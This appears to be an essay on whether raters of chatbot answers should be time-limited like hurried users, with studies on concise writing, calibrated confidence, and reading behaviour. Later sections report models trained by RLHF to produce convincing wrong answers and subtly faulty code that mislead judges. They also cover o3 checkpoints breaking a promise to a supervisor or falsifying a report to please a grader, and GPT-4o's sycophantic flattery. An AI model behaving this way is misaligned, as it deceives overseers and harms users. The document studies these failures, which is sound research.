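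Busy readers can benefit a great deal from text that is rewritten to be shorter, easier to scan and less promotional. *Concise, SCANNABLE, and Objective* summarises a 1997 study in which John Morkes and Jakob Nielsen compared five versions of a website. The control version used the promotional style that was common on the web. Compared with the control, a concise version scored 58% higher on usability, a version laid out for scanning scored 47% higher, and a version in neutral language scored 27% higher. A version with all three changes scored 124% higher.

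Todd Rogers and Jessica Lasky-Fink ran larger tests outside the laboratory. In one trial, described in *Write shorter messages* (2020), they emailed 7,002 school board members in the United States, asking them to complete a survey. Half received a 127-word message, and the other half received the same message with five sentences cut from the middle, leaving 49 words. Both versions ended with the survey link. In the long-email group, 2.7% clicked the link (roughly 95 people), compared with 4.8% in the short-email group (roughly 168).

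The 20-second reader would finish the short email with time to spare but would stop well before the link in the long one. Stopping early is only one possible cause, though, because some recipients may never have started the long email. *When Writing for Busy Readers, Less Is More*, an excerpt in Behavioral Scientist from the two researchers' book, reports a survey of 166 professionals in which all but one said they would deal with a concise email before a wordy one, judging by length alone. Moving the link to the top would not have been enough for recipients who never started reading, so the reordered answer in the example above may have a drawback that is missing from the table.

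Writers don't seem to expect short emails to work better than long ones. When Rogers and Lasky-Fink asked 148 people to predict which email would do better, 67% chose the long one. A rater who has time to read and appreciate a thorough answer could easily make the same mistake.

Of their other two trials, one changed more than length and the other changed something else. In California, they and two colleagues rewrote a letter that schools must send to parents about unexcused absences, in a trial covering 130,000 students. The standard letter had 382 words, a threatening tone and the reading level of a 15- or 16-year-old. The new one was shorter and friendlier, and a ten-year-old could read it. The researchers estimated that it was 40% more effective than the standard letter at reducing absences over the next month, which doesn't mean that absences fell by 40%. The design can't show which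 of the changes made the new letter more effective.

In the cleanest test of layout, 22,694 parents received a two-sentence request to fill in a survey. Half got it in one text message, and half got one sentence in each of two consecutive messages. The wording was identical, but splitting it raised the response rate by 15%. Rogers and Lasky-Fink think the split made the request easier to spot, though a second notification might also have caught some parents who had missed the first. Both researchers worked for EveryDay Labs, the company that ran the trial and sells this kind of communication to schools.

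These trials show that hurried people respond more often to messages that are short, plain and easy to skim. But two of the three measured success by whether people did what the sender wanted. A survey reply benefits the researcher at least as much as the respondent. The five sentences that the researchers cut from the email were mostly compliments and background, so readers lost nothing important. If a developer tested the ibuprofen answers the same way, by counting how many users went on to take a tablet, A would probably win.

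Short answers save time however the reader responds. Cutting 40 unneeded words from an answer saves each reader ten seconds, or nearly 2,800 hours across a million readers. A patient rater might not notice those 40 words, or might even reward them as thoroughness.

### Layout helps the reader, but confidence has to be earned

Quick raters reward a skimmable layout and a confident tone together, though the two have very different value for a quick user. A third answer to the ibuprofen question shows how much layout alone can do.

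> **Answer C.** Whether ibuprofen is safe for you depends on which blood pressure tablets you take. If the name ends in -pril or -sartan, or they are water tablets, ibuprofen can damage your kidneys, so it's best to ask a pharmacist before taking it. Paracetamol is usually safer. With other blood pressure tablets, you can usually take one or two 200 mg ibuprofen tablets up to three times a day, with food, for a few days.

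Someone who reads for only 20 seconds learns more from C than from B, even though C leaves out B's advice about heat packs and bed rest. C has 61 words, which take 15 seconds to read, and the warning is complete after seven.

C also makes the rater's job easier. A rater with 20 seconds to compare A and B never sees the sentence that should decide between them. When comparing A and C, the same rater reaches the kidney warning whichever answer comes first, and so has a reason to distrust A's plain yes. In Xing's terms, good layout raises the attention multiplier β without giving the rater more time. The matching view's case for skimmable answers is therefore strong, because they help both users and raters.

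But layout only makes a claim easy to find. If C opened with the false claim that ibuprofen is safe with tablets ending in -pril, it would be just as short and clear, and the hurried rater would have no way to tell that it was wrong.

A reader who can't check every answer has to decide which ones to rely on, and how confident the writer sounds is one of the few clues available. That clue can save a lot of time if it is accurate. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers. It has good grounds for 80 of them, and four of those are wrong. It is partly guessing on the other 20, and ten of those are wrong. If it sounds sure about the 80 and unsure about the 20, a user can check only the unsure ones and be left with four errors.

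If the chatbot sounds sure about everything, the user can't tell which answers to check. Checking 20 at random would leave about 11 of the 14 errors, and getting down to four would require checking about 71. At five minutes each, that would take nearly six hours, compared with an hour and 40 minutes when the tone is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often the answers are right. A busy user therefore gains more from calibrated tone than a patient one who would check everything anyway. Hedging every answer would help no more than hedging none, because the tone would still be the same for good and bad answers.

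A confident tone helps users in some answers and misleads them in others. A hurried rater who rewards that tone usually has no time to check which kind of answer they are reading.

Users can't easily tell from a chatbot's usual explanations whether its answers are right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people questions with a chatbot's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the chatbot's accuracy when they read its standard explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the answers were no more accurate and the extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

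Hurried readers may not always favour short answers. Length discouraged people from responding to the school board email, but it made people in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues trust what they read. A hurried rater might reject a long answer as too much work, or skim it and assume that so much explanation must be well supported. Short answers have an advantage in the second case too, because they contain less padding that a reader could mistake for evidence.

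Rogers and Lasky-Fink found people using a similar shortcut in the opposite direction. The survey in their email took about five minutes whichever version people received. Yet in a separate study, 29% of those who saw the short email expected the survey to take less than five minutes, against 15% of those who saw the long one. People used the email's length to guess the survey's length, though the two were unrelated. Some of the short email's success may have come from that guess rather than from clearer information.

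Steyvers and colleagues also tested a remedy. A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, which give some indication of how likely it is to be right. When the researchers matched the wording of the explanations to those probabilities, so that the chatbot expressed doubt about its less certain answers, people's estimates came closer to its real accuracy and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This worked without longer explanations. A phrase such as "I'm not sure" takes less than a second to read, so even someone who spends only 20 seconds on an answer can use it.

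## Whether a hurried rater resembles a hurried user

The matching view assumes that a rater with about as much time as a user will read an answer in about the same way. If that is false, a time limit makes raters hurry without making them resemble users. Testing the assumption requires knowing how people read chatbot answers in ordinary use, but most public evidence comes from paid participants.

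### How people read chatbot answers

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded where people looked and pointed, about ten times a second, while they questioned chatbots. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. They picked topics from a list of Wikipedia titles, asked at least three questions about each and rated the answers. The dataset, IFLLM, covers 1,336 of these tasks. Workers saw one answer at a time in 641 of them and two side by side in the other 695.

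On average, workers paid more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. They reached the end of short answers quickly and went back over them, but lingered near the beginning of longer ones. Individuals varied widely. Some read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and turned back, and some barely read the answer at all.

This fits the matching view's description of users who miss whatever comes late in a long answer. The PreferRead raters behaved similarly, skipping more words towards the end. But both groups were paid workers, so the resemblance is weak evidence about users.

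Comparing two answers also changed how people read. Workers who saw a single answer finished it early and had time to return to parts of it. Those who saw two read the left one faster than the right. They concentrated on the opening words of the right answer, and on the end of the first line and the start of the next few lines of the left one. A user normally sees one answer, so a rater who compares two reads differently from a user even without a time limit.

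The further workers read into an answer, the more likely they were to prefer it. Chang and colleagues think this is because people tend to finish answers they like, though reading more could also make people like an answer better. If their explanation is right, how long a user reads depends partly on how much they like the answer. A user who likes the opening may keep reading for another minute, but a rater with a 20-second limit has to stop even if they like it.

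The workers are imperfect stand-ins for ordinary users. Only 27 people did 80% of the tasks. Workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and rate every answer before asking the next question, and the instructions encouraged them to move the mouse to wherever they were looking. The researchers removed 24 of the original 83 workers after checking how much text they had looked at and how well they summarised the conversations. Most of these rules probably made the workers read more than users do, since someone who glances at an answer and closes the page could not appear in the data. But users with a sore back have more reason to read closely about it than workers who picked the topic from a list. The study is good evidence that reading is uneven and varies between people, but not of how many seconds users spend reading.

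Participants in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) took a median of about 30 seconds between receiving a chatbot's message and starting to type, and they got faster as the conversation went on. At four words a second, 30 seconds is enough to read about 120 words. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants spent an average of 81 seconds on an answer before evaluating it, but times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 60 seconds.

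In *Is That Clear?*, participants who first answered the chatbot's clarifying questions spent less time on its answer, whether or not it was correct. They may have expected the answer to fit because they had just explained what they needed. If so, a user's attention depends partly on the earlier conversation, and a rater who only reads the transcript may not form the same expectation.

Logs of real conversations seem a better source, but they don't show how long users spend reading. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 publicly shared conversations from five chatbots. The average answer had 1,115 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). If the text is in English, that is roughly 800 words, or about three and a half minutes of reading. The average gap before a ChatGPT user's next message was 26 minutes, which includes time spent on other things.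 Gaps were longer on average after longer answers, but answer length explained almost none of the variation between individual gaps.

Companies can collect better data than this. *SkillChain* (2026) describes a shopping assistant whose developers track the share of sessions in which the user scrolls to the end of an answer. They also track the average time on the page, which helps to separate careful reading from fast scrolling. A developer who wanted raters' time limits to match users' attention could start from records like these for each product.

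### How quickly people approve an agent's actions

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many ask the user for permission before steps such as running a command or changing a file. The user's reply is a quick judgement with real consequences, much like those the matching view is about.

Users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The company was promoting a feature that replaces manual approval, so it had a reason to stress the figure. The rate also doesn't measure attention, because a user who read every request carefully would still approve most of them if most were harmless.

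Surveys give more direct evidence of inattention. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 33.6% of software practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and one interviewee described clicking through repeated requests without looking closely. But 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred the agent to ask each time.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The same person can therefore review code carefully and approve actions carelessly within a single task. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not, possibly because heavy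 users hear about more incidents and also see more approval requests.

More reading time would not always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains, and the user can't find out what that code does by spending longer on the request.

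Users who pay little attention to each step can also supervise the whole task closely. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They let routine steps through and intervene when something looks wrong. A rater who copied only their quick approvals would leave out the interruptions that make those approvals less risky.

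### The same words, shown differently

Readers can judge identical text differently depending on how it appears on the screen. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied this on compar:IA, a French government site where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. From March 2026, the site saved money by storing answers to repeated questions. When a question came up again, the site either reused a stored answer or had the model write a new one, at random.

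New answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them. The site's designers added pauses to make stored answers look similar, but a software fault shortened the pauses. Stored answers took a median of 0.3 seconds to appear, compared with 4.3 seconds for new ones.

The researchers found 265 texts that had received votes in both forms. Excluding ties, the same text won 57% of its votes when streamed and 29% when shown all at once. Voters were also less likely to call it complete when it appeared all at once, and more likely to call it superficial or incorrect. The random draw gave a similar result. Showing an answer all at once lowered its chance of winning by about 26 percentage points.

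The study can't show why stored answers received fewer thumbs-up. Visitors may have given credit for work they could watch, or they may have found streamed text easier to follow. Part of the effect came from the contrast with a second answer that was still appearing, but stored answers also received fewer thumbs-up when both answers appeared at once. The questions were also unusual. The ten most common accounted for 62% of the answers that could have come from storage, and many were as simple as asking for the capital of France.

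Users usually watch an answer stream, while a rater may receive two finished texts, as in PreferRead. If both texts appear at once, neither has an advantage, so the votes may be less distorted than those on compar:IA. But the rater is still reading under different conditions from the user, and adjusting the time limit would not change that.

Chen and colleagues also found that, among streamed answers, taking longer made no detectable difference to the vote. But when the first answers were slow, visitors were less likely to ask a second question. About 23% normally did, and each doubling of the wait lowered that by roughly 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations.

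Slow answers are often answers to hard questions, which could have explained the drop. To separate difficulty from delay, the researchers looked at days when a model was slow for everyone because its provider was busy. The effect was about the same size. They found a similar effect in 4.4 million replies from WildChat, a collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Fewer follow-up questions are not always a loss, since a user may stop because the answer was good enough. But a busy provider is unlikely to make answers more satisfying, so the wait probably caused the extra departures.

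A vote between two answers can't show a fault they share, such as a delay, because a shared fault doesn't change which answer is better. If both are 800 words long, a hurried rater still has to choose one, and the vote won't show that a user would have given up on either.

### The same time for more words

A rater also has more to read than a user. De Langis and colleagues report that in PreferRead, the preferred answer averaged 142 words and the rejected one 130. The question and any earlier conversation added 84, for a total of 356. At 240 words a minute, a rater needs 89 seconds to read everything once. A user wrote the question and has already seen the earlier conversation, so they need to read only the 142-word answer, which takes about 36 seconds.

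| Time allowed | Words read | User with one answer (142 words) | Rater with the question and both answers (356 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 80 | 56% | 22% |
| 36 seconds | 144 | All | 40% |
| 60 seconds | 240 | All, with 24 seconds left | 67% |
| 89 seconds | 356 | All, two and a half times | All |

The reading speed is an assumption, but whatever the speed, the rater has two and a half times as much to read as the user. If both had 36 seconds, a user could read everything but a rater would get through less than half. To match a user who spends 20 seconds on an answer, a rater would need about a minute: 40 seconds for the two answers and 21 for the question and earlier conversation, with no time to go back and compare the answers.

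These are averages. Items in PreferRead ranged from 52 to 825 words, so reading one took between 13 seconds and nearly three and a half minutes, even though De Langis and colleagues had already left out the longest tenth of the original data. At the average length that Yan and colleagues found, two answers would take about seven minutes to read. Five minutes, the allowance several raters have described, would be enough for a user to read one such answer but not for a rater to read both.

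### What equal reading time leaves out

Even if a developer gave each rater exactly as much time per answer as a user spends, the rater and the user would know different things. The person with the sore back knows which blood pressure tablets they take, so if the box says ramipril, they may notice the letters "-pril" even on a quick scan of answer B. A rater who doesn't know which tablets the person takes has no reason to look for those letters. This may partly explain why outside assessors' relevance ratings matched searchers' usefulness ratings so poorly in the earlier study that Jiang and colleagues cite.

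Seeing a second answer gives the rater an advantage over the user. A rater who compares answers A and C sees the kidney warning in C, while a user who receives only A sees a plain yes with nothing to contradict it. A hurried rater can therefore be better than the user at noticing what an answer leaves out, even if the rater is worse at judging whether it fits the user's situation.

Users can also ask follow-up questions. In WildChat, Chen and colleagues found that users sent another message after 17.6% of first replies and 73.5% of later ones. Most conversations ended with the first reply, so a developer can't assume that users will fix a poor answer by asking a follow-up. In the conversations that continued, though, an incomplete first reply may have done little harm, because the user could ask for the missing part. A rater who judges that reply by itself may penalise it for an omission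 that the user would have quickly fixed.

Some users can test what they receive. A programmer who barely reads a piece of code can run it and discover in a few seconds that it fails. The person with the sore back has no comparable test, because kidney damage may not be noticeable at first. Reading quickly is therefore much safer for the programmer.

Many users return to an answer several times. Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *TraceMind*, asked 62 people to write an announcement or advertisement with a chatbot's help in sessions of about half an hour, then tested whether they could recognise individual facts from their own final drafts. The writers sometimes included facts from the chatbot that they had not taken in. Revisiting a passage, revising it and checking it against the chat were especially useful signs of what a writer had absorbed. A single timed reading does not reproduce this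 behaviour, because a user may skim a sentence when it first appears and study it 15 minutes later.

The user lives with the result, while the rater is paid by the task and moves on. Having something at stake doesn't guarantee care, since some developers approve commands without looking at them. But users can slow down when they have more to lose, which a fixed time limit prevents raters from doing.

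### Whose attention a single limit copies

Even if raters could copy users perfectly, a developer would have to decide which users to copy. Search researchers met this problem when they tried to build one typical searcher into their tests. In *User Variability and IR System Evaluation* (2015), Bailey, Moffat and colleagues asked people how many useful documents they would expect to need for various tasks. Among the simplest was finding Thailand's original name, and among the most complex was working out which recycling projects had succeeded. The answers varied with the complexity of the task, but people also disagreed substantially about the same task. These answers were expectations rather than records of what people read.

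A limit set at the average reading time may match no user's actual reading time. Suppose again that 60% of users read for 20 seconds and 40% for 60 seconds. The average is 36 seconds, so the developer gives every rater 36 seconds per answer, enough to read 144 words. Every rater would see a warning at word 100 and none would see one at word 200, but the same 40% of users would see both. The raters would therefore reward the first warning as if it reached everyone and ignore the second.

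Giving 60% of raters the short limit and 40% the long one would fix this example, but the developer would also need to know how reading times vary and whether they depend more on the task or on the person. The evidence on that is mixed. Bailey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which White and Kelly used reading times to infer which documents searchers found relevant. Adjusting the time threshold to the task improved the search results, while adjusting it to the individual made them worse. That suggests setting limits by type of question. But among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, the freedom they gave their agents varied more between people than between activities, and those who gave more freedom also approved more actions without close review. For coding agents, a separate limit for each activity would still combine people with very different habits.

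### Whether a rough match is good enough

A defender of the matching view can accept all of this and reply that no rater is exactly like the user, and that a rater with an hour and a reference book is even less like someone reading on a phone than a hurried rater is. If both raters are unrealistic, a developer might do better with the hurried one, who feels some of the user's impatience.

Research on search systems gives this reply some support. Bailey and colleagues cite work by Ellen Voorhees, who found that the ranking of search systems stayed reasonably stable when different judges supplied the relevance labels. A judge can therefore be useful without closely resembling the user. But this finding supports using careful judges as much as hurried ones. Bailey and colleagues also cite their own experiment, in which judges with different levels of expertise gave consistently different labels,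 which raised doubts about how robust the rankings were. Hurry probably has a consistent effect too, since hurried judges repeatedly miss the same kinds of fault.

Giving raters a realistic reading time may not help much. It made little difference to the ratings in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, even though the students were judging pages they had found themselves, for a task they were working on. Raters who share only the user's time limit are unlikely to benefit more than those students did.

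The reply is most convincing for length and layout. A rough match is enough there, because a rater with a minute per pair will notice that an answer takes too long to reach the point, whether the typical user reads for 20 seconds or 40. The reply is much less convincing for facts that a quick reading can't check. A user who trusts answer A may learn about the kidney risk later from a pharmacist or a blood test, but by then the rater's choice is already in the training data.

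## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a quick reader

One mistaken choice by a rater does little harm, but training multiplies any kind of error that raters tend to accept. The main argument for the careful-reader view is that if users miss the same errors as raters, those errors will become more common without users noticing or complaining.

### How approval can rise while answers get worse

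Suppose raters miss 30% of a chatbot's errors and users also miss 30%. Both groups miss 9% of the errors if they miss them independently, but 30% if they miss the same ones. The more closely raters copy the way users read, the closer the share that both miss gets to 30%.

Training then changes which errors the chatbot makes. Suppose 60% of its answers are right, 30% are plainly wrong and 10% are wrong but convincing. Hurried raters approve 80% of the right answers, 10% of the plainly wrong ones and 90% of the convincing errors. The convincing errors get a higher approval rate than the right answers because they contain no awkward exceptions. In a simplified version of reinforcement learning, each round multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its approval rate, then rescales the shares so they add up to 100%.

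| Rounds of training | Right | Plainly wrong | Convincing but wrong | Answers approved | Approved answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 60% | 80% |
| 2 | 82% | 1% | 17% | 81% | 81% |
| 10 | 65% | 0% | 35% | 84% | 62% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% | 64% | 86% | 34% |

The first two rounds help a great deal because they remove the obvious errors. After that, approval keeps rising while the share of correct answers falls, even though the raters judge in the same way throughout. At the start, their approval is a fairly good sign that an answer is correct, so a developer could reasonably use it to measure the chatbot. After 20 rounds, two-thirds of the answers they approve are wrong. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure becomes less reliable once it is the target.

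The penalty for drifting too far from the starting model limits this effect, but a developer who sees only the approval figures can't tell when to stop training.

The decline depends on the assumption that hurried raters approve convincing errors more often than right answers. If they approved only 60% of these errors, 99% of the answers would be right after ten rounds. Raters can miss some errors as long as they prefer a right answer to the most convincing wrong one. The 20-second reader in the ibuprofen example fails to do this when choosing A over B, but might choose C over A because C puts the kidney warning first.

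### An experiment with three-minute and ten-minute limits

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training of this kind misleads real people. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The study used small open models of the time and two tasks with known right answers.

In the first task, the model answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test by Pang and colleagues. It chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS collection. Each problem had 34 automatic tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

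People then judged answers from the models before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 people hired through the freelance site Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,600 words, or 15 minutes of reading). For the programs, ten university students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

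Wen and colleagues trained the models with three rewards. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY stories and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, where, they note, voters may spend as little as a minute. The programming reward was based on whether a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose it after a pilot study in which the students usually checked a program with two or three simple tests.

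| Source of the reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on QuALITY arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easiest programming tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, judges approved more answers in all three cases, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The share of wrong answers they accepted (the false positive rate) rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. With the first reward, judges were wrong more than half the time after training.

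The judges made more errors after the model was trained, but not because they had become lazier. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540). The increase in errors was widespread rather than limited to a few gullible people, affecting between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the reward.

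After training, the models' arguments were more consistent, their invented or selectively chosen evidence was more believable, and their reasoning mistakes were subtler. Their programs contained fewer of the obvious slips that the students looked for first. The programs were also harder to read, so the students relied more on simple tests, which the faulty programs now tended to pass.

In one pair of faulty programs, the trained model's version passed every test the student wrote but only 27% of the full test set. The untrained model's version passed 58% of the full set but failed the student's first test, so the student rejected it.

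The programming reward, passing the two easiest tests, correlated with the students' ratings at 0.59, almost as closely as the students' ratings correlated with each other (0.63). The tests therefore predicted a student's opinion well, but training a model to pass them made the students' opinions less accurate.

In this experiment, three or ten minutes was too little time to judge answers on these tasks once training had favoured those that looked right. All the judges had a time limit, so the experiment can't show how much better they would have done without one.

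### What the judges without a time limit could see

The first reward in the table complicates both views, because it came from the verdicts of people with no time limit. Wen and colleagues took those verdicts from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Training on them still raised the false positive rate by about as much as training on Chatbot Arena votes.

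The likely reason is that Khan and colleagues' judges never saw the stories. The experiment tested whether people can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. In some trials two models argued for opposite answers, and in others one model argued for one answer. Judges saw which quotations matched the text. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% with one model, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the answers.

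The reward model trained on these verdicts had less information than the judges. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the model received only the question, the two possible answers and an argument. Without the story or a way to check quotations, it could learn what a successful argument sounded like but not whether the argument was true.

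The people with unlimited time therefore couldn't see the story, and those who could see it had only three minutes. Neither group could judge as reliably as the people who set QuALITY's answer key, who had both the story and unlimited time. Under the careful-reader view, raters need a way to look things up as well as time.

Khan and colleagues also showed that selecting arguments for approval can mislead a judge who can't check them. They had a single adviser write several arguments and kept the one that a model standing in for the judge rated most persuasive. As the adviser became more persuasive, the judge became less accurate. When two advisers argued for opposite answers, greater persuasiveness made the judge more accurate, probably because the opponent could point out weaknesses that the judge would otherwise have missed. The judges in this comparison were language models, but the result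 suggests that flaws a judge would miss do less harm when someone is trying to point them out.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, using the answer key for QuALITY and the full set of tests for the programs. The models gave more correct answers, and the false positive rate rose much less than in the main experiment. The people judging the programs also became better calibrated in their confidence.

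On the reading task, the arguments were often unconvincing, and many judges said they were unsure. The reward depended only on the answer, so training did nothing to improve the arguments. Rewarding only correctness can therefore give a hurried user more right answers but no good way to recognise them. What readers take in still matters, as the matching view holds, even when the facts are right.

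### A dispute about the training

Chandna and colleagues set out to build on the experiment and found problems in its code. The model being trained on QuALITY saw only about the first 480 tokens of each story, roughly a tenth of the average length. When they asked GPT-4o to check, it judged that the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer about 87% of the questions. The model being trained could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise one, so arguing persuasively was almost the only way to raise the reward.

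Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern with the Chatbot Arena reward, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model that could handle long texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

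With the stories shortened again and the newer model still in use, accuracy stayed close to chance. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so part of the original result may have depended on the older model or the way it was prompted. Most of the gain in accuracy came from access to the story.

Wen and colleagues told the critics that the missing information was deliberate, because people who evaluate answers often have limited information too. This comparison is reasonable for the reward model, since a rater with three minutes may read the argument but very little of the story, and a reward model without the story has the same limitation in an extreme form. The comparison is less convincing for the model writing the answers, because developers normally try to give a chatbot the document it is asked about.

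The dispute narrows what the experiment shows. Training did make wrong answers more convincing to real people, and the critics did not repeat that part of the study. They retested only one of the three rewards, though the other reading reward was also missing the story. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short and that a length limit might have encouraged dense code, but they did not retrain the model for that task.

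The size of the effect is therefore a poor guide to what a well-run lab should expect. The result applies most directly to questions that the chatbot can't answer and the rater can't check. A chatbot that can find the right answer can earn approval by giving it, and Chandna and colleagues' model did this even though the reward came from ordinary people's votes. This favors the matching view, but the reward model had the whole story in front of it, which a hurried rater would not.

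### When a model follows the grader instead of the user

The argument so far requires only that training reinforces whatever earns approval. A capable model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of training that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

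A model serving its users and a model serving its grader behave identically when the same behavior satisfies both. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs by further training two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewarded finishing a task above all else, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse.

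Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, in a situation where keeping the promise meant failing a coding task. Copies of a version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if they believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they believed it rewarded honesty. For a version from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, gave a similar pattern.

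The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or OpenAI's leadership, though the increase was clear on some tests and weak or uncertain on others. Choices between users and leadership changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to the invented documents.

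The grader in this study was an automatic code checker, not a hurried person, and OpenAI never released these versions. Although the findings don't show that chat models study their raters' habits, they weaken the assumption that a chatbot trained on quick judgements will still follow a user's clear wishes. If a user asks for every exception to a rule and the model has learned that graders prefer a short answer, it may give a short answer anyway.

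The conflict between satisfying the grader and helping users disappears only to the extent that the grader wants what users want. A rater who has the user's reading time still lacks the user's knowledge and reasons for asking. Careful raters would reward better answers, but a model that gives those answers only because it expects careful grading might stop when it expects none.

### When users supplied the reward themselves

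Raters match users most closely when users do the rating themselves. OpenAI partly did this in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Among several changes, the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

The updated model became sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Bloomberg reported an exchange, retold in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs, and ChatGPT supplied them.

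OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes.

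The checks before release also relied heavily on users' approval. OpenAI tested the update with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automatic evaluations looked good too, but OpenAI had no sycophancy measure among those it used to approve releases. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

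In this case, the same kind of judgement helped train the model and then test it. If people enjoy flattery when they press the thumbs-up button, they are likely to enjoy it in a trial too, so the trial can't reveal that training has gone too far. Training and testing shared this blind spot even though raters and users did not differ.

But time pressure may not have been the cause, since someone can read a flattering answer slowly, to the end, and still like it. An outside rater might have recognised the flattery more easily because it wasn't addressed to them. The episode is therefore evidence against treating users' immediate approval as sufficient, but only indirect evidence against short reading times.

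### Whether many quick checks can replace a few careful ones

The way the episode ended suggests a defence of quick judgements. The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, by OpenAI's count, even a rare fault will reach someone who recognises it. OpenAI concluded that real use helps reveal subtle problems, such as changes in tone, that its evaluations miss.

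The reply has some merit, because users know things that a few raters can't. Some people who ask about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets are nurses, and some have already had kidney trouble. A careful rater without medical training might miss what they would see at once.

Whether adding readers helps depends on how the developer uses their judgements. Suppose each reader has a 65% chance of accepting a wrong answer, which is about the false positive rate that Wen and colleagues found after training on the QuALITY verdicts. If 25 people read the answer independently, at least one will almost certainly object, but a majority will accept it about 94% of the time. A reward model trained on their votes would learn that the answer is good, and collecting more votes would not fix this.

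A few objections are therefore a valuable warning, even though they carry almost no weight as votes. Hurried readers also reject good material, as they did in Rahbariasl's experiment, so the developer needs someone with time and access to the facts to find out which objections are justified. A large number of quick checks can help that person decide where to look, but they can't replace a careful reading.

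The GPT-4o episode fits this description. Trial users judged the update favourably on average, and the sign of trouble came from a few expert testers, whose doubts OpenAI overruled. Users at large did catch the fault, but only after the update had reached everyone, and they could see it on the screen, often in conversation after conversation.

Even then, users don't complain about some faults. A user who takes ibuprofen on the advice of answer A may feel better the same day and press thumbs-up, and is unlikely to change the rating if kidney damage comes to light weeks later.

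## Whether the user's quick choice or considered judgement should count

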